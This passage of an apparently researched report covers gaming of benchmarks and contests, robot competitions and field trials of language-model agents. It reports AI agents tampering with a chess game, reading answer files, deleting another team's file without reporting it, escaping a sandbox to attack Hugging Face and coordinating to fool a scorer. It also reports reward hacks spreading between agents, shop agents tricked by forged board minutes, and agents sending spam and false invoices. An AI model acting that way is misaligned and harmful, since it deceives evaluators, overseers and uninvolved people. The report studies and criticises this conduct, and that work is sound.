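| LANL Earthquake Prediction (2019) | A research paper described the test data, with summary statistics and a graph |

In the SETI contest, a team could predict the answers from the date on each file without analysing any radio signals. Using the date is a deliberate choice, but a program that learns from examples could pick up the difference in number formats without its builders noticing. Teams exploit leaks "knowingly or unknowingly", as Sculley and colleagues write, and the score is wrong in both cases.

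These leaks became known because many competitors examined the data closely. But a leak helps a team more when its rivals don't know about it. Competitors therefore had a reason not to report the leaks they found, so there may be more than the known cases.

Every major language model that Sculley and colleagues had tested contained detailed information about the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets, which is a case of contamination. They propose that evaluators treat a test for generative AI as leaked as soon as anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. The drawback is that other researchers can then no longer repeat exactly the same test.

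They also report that repeated attempts did less harm than they had expected. Research on past Kaggle contests found that rankings on the public leaderboard closely matched rankings on hidden data, even though teams can check the leaderboard during a contest and could tune their programs to it. For older kinds of machine learning, at least, careless data preparation seems to have been a bigger problem than repeated attempts by thousands of teams.

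### Twenty-seven private attempts

Repeated attempts do more damage when a company can keep the bad results to itself. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, an online leaderboard for language models that has since changed its name to LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which on the usual scale gives

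P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

where s_A and s_B are the two models' ratings. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57% of the votes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million such comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that some companies had tested several unreleased variants at once and published only the score of the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

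Researchers at Cohere, a company that builds language models, noticed in 2024 that visitors saw its model less often than larger rivals' models. When they asked the organisers why, they learned about the private tests. They then collected data from the site for three months to identify the hidden entries. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, so several of the researchers had a stake in the outcome.

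Publishing only the best of several scores inflates it even if all the variants are equally good, because votes are partly a matter of luck. If each of N variants has the same true rating s, and chance errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected highest score is

E[highest score] = s + c·σ

where c depends only on N. The table assumes that σ is 10 points.

| Variants tested | c | Expected gain from luck alone |
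|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. This is right, because with margins of about 20 points either way, identical copies would differ by at least 17 points roughly a quarter of the time. But it does not answer the criticism, since a company that can hide the lower score benefits from this noise.

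### How much did it help?

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

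By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a σ of about 27, well above the chance error for the identical copies. So most of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences between variants. Such differences do exist, since two different versions of a larger model that Cohere entered scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that is harder to explain by chance.

LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is fair if the chosen variant is better in general, but it may only be better at pleasing the site's visitors. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that answers with bulleted lists or of a certain length tend to do well there. If a variant wins only by pleasing visitors, the leaderboard has the same weakness as the Loebner Prize, except that a crowd does the judging.

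Private tests also give a company more of the visitors' questions to train on. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would vote.

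LMArena also denied favouring large companies. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025, although some were part of the researchers' experiment. But it promised to state explicitly that any company may test several variants, which suggests the old policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues saw no private entries from academic laboratories.

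LMArena then made two changes. From May 2025, if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena marked its model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it introduced a "preliminary" label for any released model that it had first tested anonymously. New votes correct well for luck because they are independent of the votes that led the company to choose the model. But neither rule requires a company to publish its low scores, which was the researchers' first recommendation.

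### Entering a different model

Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard from the one it released to the public. The leaderboard's operators described the entry as a model customised "to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons after questions from the community, and added the public version to the site.

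The operators attributed the problem to Meta's interpretation of their policy, so this may not have been a deliberate breach. But Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview reported by The Decoder that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was starting a rival company at the time, but the admission also reflects badly on an organisation he had helped to lead.

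The rules are now stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tests is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the model is removed until Arena can retest it. An April 2026 version of the policy also requires Arena to remove a model that is not publicly released within two weeks of its score.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisation that enforces these rules has reached $100 million in annualised revenue from its paid evaluation service. If the companies on the leaderboard are also its customers, it has a reason not to offend them. This is not evidence of bias, but it makes published votes and outside audits more important.

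### When the AI itself cheats

In all these cases people did the gaming, but AI agents can also do it without being asked. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which language models had to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board. An older model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs. Because the models had no honest way to win, these rates are weak evidence of how often they cheat on tasks they can do.

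Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on more ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

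The order of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

Cheating can make up a large part of a benchmark score. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and checked every record. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Some looked up published solutions online, and others read the answers from the test system's files.

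Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. Under the harshest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning, and the models that still cheated shifted from web searches towards probing the test system.

Evaluators need to check for cheating themselves, because an agent may not admit to it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, urges evaluators to search the records of agents' runs for cheating. Its own audit combined an automated search with human review, and NIST warned that the search could still miss cases.

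The most serious known case happened in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that had no internet access and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the agents were looking for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

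### Cheating that spreads

Agents also copy one another's cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave them programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

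Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents working alone also cheated more when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted: 30 of 68 did, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this.

When a contest publishes accepted solutions between rounds, an undetected cheat can become a model for other entrants. Catching it later only partly undoes this effect. In one experiment, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing them.

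A warning from an honest agent worked better, cutting the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. But when the cheat had already been accepted into the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

The results depend heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may change with the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest code could never pass every test. Agents might have less reason to copy a cheat in a contest where honest code can pass.

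### Are live events harder to game than benchmarks?

Selective entry is much harder at a live event. A team that brought 27 robots would have to race them all in front of a crowd, and could not withdraw the bad results afterwards. A manufacturer can get extra chances by supplying several teams, as Honor did in Beijing's 400-metre final, but everyone can see how each robot did.

Organisers can also keep tasks secret until the event begins, which rules out memorised answers. Sculley and colleagues call competitions the "gold standard" largely because of these new tasks and the safeguards around them. That goes too far because new tests are also untried, and Kaggle's leaks occurred in contests prepared by competent, careful people. The AI Cyber Challenge had a better defence against gaming when it judged patches, which also had to withstand rival teams' crash-causing inputs.

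Other kinds of gaming are easier at a live event. When a few tasks decide the result and teams know the course in advance, they can gain by building a machine for exactly those tasks. At the Robotics Challenge, a design that suited a single task was worth an eighth of the points, but a similar approach would barely change a score averaged over hundreds of varied problems. Human judges add another weakness that an answer key doesn't have.

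Mistakes are also harder to correct. Dreadnode could review 1,518 records, remove the passes obtained by cheating and recalculate the score. The organisers of a race can disqualify a winning robot, but they would have to run the race again to find out how it would have done without the trick.

Hidden human help is a particular risk in robot contests. Time penalties for remote control, like the one in Beijing's 2026 half marathon, give teams a reason to hide a human operator. Spectators can't see radio signals, so verifying that a robot is autonomous requires checking its communications as well as watching it.

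## What do competitions do to research?

Even when nobody cheats, a competition changes what researchers work on. Unlike a research grant, which pays for a plan, usually before anyone knows whether it will work, a prize pays only for a result. The sponsor therefore does not have to guess who will succeed, and the entrants bear most of the cost of failure. They must finish a working system by the deadline. The shared task draws many groups to one problem, and publicity gives them a reason to enter besides the money.

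Karim Lakhani, a Harvard researcher who studies contests, told Xconomy (2009) that entrants in most competitions spend far more than they can win back. He thinks they also compete for status, a chance to learn from rivals, and fun. The ANA Avatar XPRIZE offered $10 million in prizes, and its teams raised more than $50 million. This is a bargain for the sponsor, but whether research benefits depends on what the same people would otherwise have done.

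### Medals for farm machinery

Arguments about prizes often rest on a few famous stories, such as the reward Britain offered in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea. Khan warns in *Inventing Prizes* that such cases may mislead. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) uses a much larger record, the yearly competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and tools, and the society made 1,986 awards. It announced most prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries in practice, for instance by running harvesters on a working farm.

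The researchers compared each type of machinery with itself over time, to see whether more prizes brought more entrants and more patents.

| Change in the prizes announced | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | 7% more | Less than 1% more |
| One more medal | 12% more | 8% more |
| One more gold medal | 53% more | 12–16% more |

Medals seem to have mattered more than cash prizes, which on average were worth only about a third of the price of one machine. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by 23%, but making each prize bigger did not. Brunt and colleagues think that inventors mainly wanted the society's approval to show to buyers. The estimated effect of gold medals on entries is uncertain, however, because the society often offered a gold medal and more money together. The effect was no longer statistically significant once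 the researchers allowed for the money.

The evidence on patents is weaker than the evidence on entrants. Over the whole century, the prizes had no significant effect on patenting. An effect appeared only between 1856 and 1872, when the society covered a third of all machinery types each year in a fixed rotation. The researchers trust these years most because the society could not steer prizes towards fields that were already booming. But such steering can't explain why the prizes looked less effective in the other years, since it should have made them look more effective. A likelier explanation is that the rotation gave inventors up to three years' notice of upcoming prizes.

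Prizes may also just move inventors from one problem to another. Brunt and colleagues found no significant tendency for inventors to switch fields when a prize was offered, and concluded in 2011 that switching could not explain the results. In the 2012 version of the paper, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas allow that switching explains part of the results.

*Prestige and Profit* is less encouraging. It studied several thousand prizes from another British body, the Royal Society of Arts, and found that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. The two results may be compatible, because the Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, while the agricultural society let inventors have both a prize and a patent.

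### How many entrants are too many?

A sponsor also has to decide how many people to let in. Each new entrant might have the winning idea, but also lowers everyone else's chance of winning, which gives them less reason to try hard. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a site where programmers compete to solve short problems. TopCoder divides entrants into separate "rooms", each holding its own contest on the same problem, so the study could compare contests of different sizes. It used data from 9,661 contests on 645 problems.

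Each additional competitor lowered a room's average score by about five points, after allowing for skill. The drop was about as large in contests without prize money, so entrants were not simply calculating their expected winnings. But a sponsor usually cares about the best answer, not the average one. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score among n entrants is

E[best score] = m(n) + c(n)·σ

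Here m(n) is the average score, which falls as n grows, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The factor c(n) is the same kind that inflated the best of several private entries on Chatbot Arena, and it rises from 1.74 for 15 entrants to 1.87 for 20. If five extra entrants each lower the average by five points, they reduce it by 25 points in total. The increase in c(n) offsets this only if σ is at least 25 / 0.13, or about 190 points.

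So a crowd should help when answers vary a lot, and the study found that it does. It measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of fields of knowledge the problem drew on. On a simple mathematics problem, 82% of 264 submissions were correct, and more rivals would mostly have discouraged people. A problem about basketball tactics combined geometry, graph theory and probability, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it. On mixed problems like this one, additional entrants raised the best score.

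In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 755 contests with random assignment. Most people did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better.

Robot contests probably count as uncertain problems, since nobody knows the best design in advance. That favours open entry, but a robotics group can spend a year on an entry that fails, while a TopCoder programmer loses an evening.

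### What robotics has gained

Competitions reward work that is hard to publish. A useful robot needs cameras, arms and software that run together for an hour, but achieving this may not qualify as a new idea for a journal paper. In the Avatar final, failing one task ended a run, so some teams built software that monitored their systems and restarted crashed components.

Competitions also bring in newcomers. SDU Robotics of the University of Southern Denmark won the robot-assembly contest at the 2018 World Robot Summit in Japan, the first competition it had entered. Another entrant, 3up, was a group of enthusiasts working in their free time. The Avatar contest attracted 99 teams from 20 countries, including one-person teams and school students, but not all of them had a realistic chance. The average team had three members at registration and 15 by the final, and the most successful teams came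 from well-funded laboratories.

The driverless races had the largest effect on careers and companies. Stanford's Sebastian Thrun started Google's driverless-car project. Chris Urmson, technical director of Carnegie Mellon's team in 2007, later led that project and co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. *Robots Assembling Machines* (Von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues, 2019) credits the races with many start-ups and with eventually drawing every car manufacturer into autonomy research. The races' influence is hard to prove, since many of these people already worked on robots, and cheaper computers and sensors would have helped the field anyway. Still, the races brought future colleagues and investors together, which a journal article would be unlikely to do.

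In *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020), Corke, Dayoub and colleagues argue more broadly that standard data, competition and fast publication together produce fast progress, and that data sets without a competition achieve little. Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images. A yearly contest based on it began in 2010, and in 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat earlier methods by a wide margin. The contest made the improvement obvious. But faster graphics chips and the size of the data set also contributed, and one success isn't enough to tell how much each cause mattered. Corke and colleagues also admit that far fewer people can take part in robotics, which needs robots, people who know how to run them, and space.

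### Narrow solutions

A contest can also reward equipment that is useless outside it. Anderson and colleagues give the example of RoboCup's ball-kicking devices. Another example is RoboCup's 2005 rescue contest, which gave extra points for detecting the same victim with several kinds of sensor. An operator could spot a victim through the robot's camera, then earn more points by aiming heat, motion and carbon dioxide detectors at the same place. This gave teams a reason to buy sensors instead of working on finding victims.

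Detailed rules encourage this. One of the paper's authors had to repaint the lines on a RoboCup pitch at two in the morning because they were 2 mm too wide and a team said its vision system could not handle them. A household robot with that weakness would be worthless. Teams also help write the rules, which makes special devices harder to ban.

Von Drigalski and colleagues describe similar shortcuts in contests meant to improve robots' grip. In Amazon's first warehouse contest, suction could lift most of the items, so the hard part was recognising them. In a 2016 grasping contest, the winners stuck foam cubes to every object, which let an imprecise robot pick them up. Both shortcuts were clever, and a warehouse might well prefer suction to a robotic hand, but neither taught anyone much about grasping.

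The World Robot Summit shows that avoiding tricks does not solve the problem. Its 16 teams had to sort parts into trays, fit parts onto a board and assemble a belt drive (a motor that turns a pulley through a rubber belt). Only FA.COM, a Japanese industrial team that came third, completed the belt drive. It used a conventional factory set-up with mostly off-the-shelf tools, which it estimated took six person-months, while SDU Robotics estimated 80 for its own system. Von Drigalski and colleagues conclude that new algorithms and greater autonomy were not associated with success at assembly, and they doubt that this kind of contest can push researchers to depart radically from existing methods.

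That conclusion is a little harsh. FA.COM's run took 50 minutes and seven restarts, whereas an untrained person needs six to eight minutes. The team also did poorly at sorting parts, and its six months don't include the decades of industrial development it built on. The contest usefully showed that ordinary automation was still the best way to assemble a known product, though researchers developing new methods had hoped for a different result.

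### What disappears when a team disbands

After a contest, students graduate, team members move to other jobs, and those who remain struggle to find a journal that will publish their results. About a year after the World Robot Summit, von Drigalski and colleagues knew of only one team, tenth-placed BerlinAUTs, that had published an article on its system.

Members of six teams therefore wrote the paper together and surveyed all 16 teams. Nine replied, and all nine expected to use their systems again. This suggests that less was lost than the paper's writers feared, though a plan made soon after a contest is weak evidence. Eight of the nine had built their systems from scratch. The Japanese team O2AS complained that setting up a system and connecting its parts took far too much effort. If every team solves these problems alone and publishes nothing, teams in the next contest will have to solve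 them again.

### How the Avatar prize changed course

When the XPRIZE Foundation launched the ANA Avatar XPRIZE in 2018, it wanted a robot that would let an untrained person act at least 100 km away. It later dropped the minimum distance and emphasized making operators feel present and able to connect with people at the other end. In the 2021 semifinals, judges used the robots to do a puzzle with someone, hold a business meeting and visit a museum. About two-thirds of the points depended on the judges' impressions.

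In the final, robots instead crossed a 40-metre course made to look like another planet and attempted ten tasks in a fixed order, such as finding the heavier of several canisters, undoing a bolt with a drill and picking out a rough rock by touch. Impressions now counted for a third of the points, and speed decided ties. The organisers had a good reason for the change, because in 99% of semifinal entries the person meeting the robot felt that the operator could understand them, so more questions about conversation would not have separated the teams. But the final was also a public show, and *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition*, whose authors include organisers, judges and competitors, reports the criticism that the final arguably failed the contest's original purpose.

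Teams built what the new rules rewarded:

- The floor was flat, so 15 of the 17 finalists used wheels. One team put its two-legged robot on a wheeled base.
- No team covered its robot in touch-sensitive skin, which might matter for a hug or for nursing care but earned no points.
- Team Northeastern put a microphone near the robot's hand so that the operator could hear it scrape the rough rock.
- NimbRo, the winner, gave its operator a "cheat sheet" on how to do the tasks.

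Pollen Robotics, a French company, rose from 12th in the semifinals to second in the final, while iCub fell from second to 14th after its walking robot had an accident. Five months before the final, teams had received sample objects that closely resembled the ones used in it.

NimbRo finished in 5 minutes 50 seconds. A person on site would probably have needed one or two minutes, so this was impressive for an operator with less than an hour's training. The technology's later use is less clear. *Analysis and Perspectives* lists journal articles, workshops and a professional group on telepresence, but no avatar in regular use. Hugging Face bought Pollen Robotics in 2025, but the purchase does not show that anyone uses the company's robots as avatars. The prize produced better remote-controlled robots, but there is little evidence so far that it produced the new form of travel its sponsors wanted.

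### Which remedies have worked?

The best evidence is for changing the task. Anderson and colleagues helped run HuroCup, a contest in which one humanoid robot has to do well in eight events. In 2004 about half the teams used infrared distance sensors to avoid obstacles. The organisers added holes and gates, which infrared detects poorly, and fewer teams used the sensors afterwards. When the organisers banned the sensors in 2009, few complained. Combining many events also discouraged specialised hardware. Teams rarely added a throwing motor for basketball, because its weight would have hurt them in running and weightlifting. Anderson and colleagues give no exact counts and were judging their own contest, but the mechanism is convincing.

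A surprise in a competition pushes teams to prepare for the unexpected only if it is worth many points. At the World Robot Summit, teams learned about some new parts the day before the last task and received them two hours before their run. They could also score in that task by assembling the familiar belt drive, which may have earned them many of their points. Teams had spent only about 5% of their effort preparing for the surprise.

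Late changes can also be unfair. The organisers of the DARPA Robotics Challenge advise finalising the rules several months ahead, even if they are imperfect (Pippine, Strauss and colleagues, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)*, 2017). Organisers can keep the rules stable and the test unpredictable if they publish the scoring and the types of task early but keep the exact objects and layout secret.

Staged funding lets groups without rich backers compete and ends support for weak projects early. DARPA gave 11 software teams up to $375,000 each, and 115 more entered at their own expense. It then used a contest in simulation to select seven teams to receive up to $750,000 and an Atlas robot, and the 2013 trials helped it choose whom to fund for the finals. Pippine and colleagues describe this system but do not test it. Early rounds can only identify teams that are good at the contest, so staged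 funding does not prevent narrow solutions.

Requiring teams to release their code preserves the most detail. It let researchers work out why the AI Cyber Challenge finalists' systems had broken down, although few outsiders can afford to run those systems. Robotics code is harder to share, since code written for one robot may be useless on another.

Published post-mortems are cheaper and also cover hardware and human mistakes. The agricultural society's judges wrote detailed reports on each trial in the nineteenth century. In 1877 they tested machines for binding sheaves of corn and withheld the gold medal because none worked well enough. A year later they gave it to an improved machine from the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick. The chance to try again probably mattered more than the report. Nobody seems to have measured whether later teams read such reports and avoid the same mistakes,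 but the World Robot Summit made it easier to find out by using ordinary catalogue parts, which any laboratory can buy to attempt the same belt drive.

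## What have field trials of language-model agents shown?

Most field trials of language-model agents offer no prize, so nobody builds a system to suit the rules. Researchers give an agent real money or a real account and let it deal with whatever customers and websites do. Since 2025, agents have run shops, a café and online businesses, published an app and traded with real money. They have been fairly good at setup tasks such as finding suppliers and filling in forms, but most of the businesses have lost money.

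### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work for an hourly fee and posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

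The agent quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch chocolate milk, and refused orders for dangerous items. But it ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff and so qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent agreed and said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. On 1 April it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer, which a language model cannot do.

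Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a better-run shop that had far fewer weeks with a loss. Anthropic had switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had let it see what it had paid for each item and collect money before ordering. One of the most useful changes was telling the agent to check prices and delivery times before making a quote.

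Anthropic added a second agent to act as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had the same weaknesses, so one was a poor check on the other.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions changed too. The customers also became less demanding, since staff had begun to tire of asking for deals. The agents could still be misled. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

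### Journalists as customers

The Wall Street Journal tested the shop in its newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine and recorded its contents, described the trial in an article that To Vima republished.

The first version of the agent used Sonnet 3.7 and kept to its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One spent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced a day of free goods. Another cited a made-up company rule, and the agent cut all its prices to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

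After a week, Anthropic brought in the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive. It refused requests for discounts for a while. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet machine produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all sales for profit. The two agents discussed this, accepted it, and made everything free again.

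The customers were seventy journalists with nothing to lose, who are not typical, so we can't infer much from the losses about an ordinary week. Anthropic also told Stern that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it sells. Both companies suspected that the long conversations had crowded out the agent's instructions. But a real shop would have some dishonest customers, and any trick that worked could spread. Like the ring trick in Go, the forgery required somebody looking for a weakness, and Anthropic's sales figures would not have revealed that weakness.

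### What the simulation leaves out

Andon Labs had tested models on Vending-Bench, a simulated version of the same job, before it opened the real shop. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email and moves stock into the machine. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

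In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The record has risen by about $822 a month. From these scores alone, one would expect a current model to run a small shop at a healthy profit.

The simulation differs from the real shops mainly in its people. Its customers can demand refunds, but it seems to have nothing like a newsroom full of people arguing with the agent all day. It also places the machine where people already want to buy snacks. Andon Labs has narrowed the gap by adding problems like those that arose with its real machines, such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. This is a clear benefit of the field trials, because every new model is now tested on those problems and anyone can compare the results.

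A high balance may also hide bad conduct, and a score that counts only money would reward that conduct. The office shop lost money partly because the agent was too eager to please, but newer models may go too far the other way. According to a TechCrunch post relayed in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026), Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded to reach a record result in the simulation.

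### A café and a gift shop

In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. People made the coffee and took instructions over Slack. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. By mid-May, it had spent more than $16,000 and sold only $5,700 worth of goods.

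Some of the spending went on setup, but some was wasted. The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, the agent could no longer take it into account.

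Sales seem to have fallen since then. The earlier total of $5,700 in about four weeks comes to roughly $200 a day. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, which would have to average more than $20 each to match the earlier daily sales. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

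Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports that Andon Labs' agent-run gift shop in San Francisco was also losing money in September, although its employees were content. The agent had a similar memory problem. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A human manager might well have done the same, but the agent had forgotten a policy it had written, and someone had to remind it.

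Neither trial had a human manager running a similar business for comparison. Many new cafés lose money in their first months, so the losses alone do not show that the AI was worse than a person. The gloves and the forgotten policy are better evidence, because a competent manager would rarely make those mistakes.

### Fifteen businesses without a profit

Andon Labs came closer to a field competition with a contest that began on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five online businesses that it had invented for 77 hours, with $1,000 for each business. The agents had bank accounts, web hosting and a way to take payments. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the rules allowed no human help and no unsolicited messages to strangers. The agents also had to sell something that a customer could not get just by asking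 a chatbot.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the sales and losses of each business, from which the averages in the table follow.

| Model | Sales | Businesses that sold anything | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | 0 of 5 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | 4 of 5 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | 1 of 5 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

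Astra won because it spent the least. A business that never opened would have lost nothing and beaten all 15, much as an idle system would have come third in the Cyber Grand Challenge. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable. Andon Labs thought Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

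The order of the top two, Astra and Claude, could easily be luck. If someone shuffled their ten results at random into two groups of five, the averages would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The official ranking is based on these averages, but the evidence that Claude was better at finding customers is stronger. Four of its businesses made a sale and none of Astra's did, and a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 5% of the time.

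The contest also lasted only 77 hours. Even GPT-6 Astra's average profit in the simulation, about $41 a day, would come to $132 in that time, and agents in the simulation did not have to find customers. A person with $1,000 and three days might not have made a profit either, but Andon Labs' table includes no human entrants for comparison.

Two earlier trials had looser rules. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a live phone app for 24 hours, with $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. The app gained five users and no revenue. The agent's balance fell by only $99.50, so most of the $447 loss in the headline was presumably the cost of running the model.

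Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing and sent 2,797 spam emails. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers from an online forum and wrote to them. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Most of the agents were idle most of the time, and one was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

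The instruction to make as much money as possible may have encouraged this behaviour. The behaviour still matters because an owner might give an agent a similar instruction, and because the people who received the invoices had not agreed to take part in a test.

### An app in the App Store

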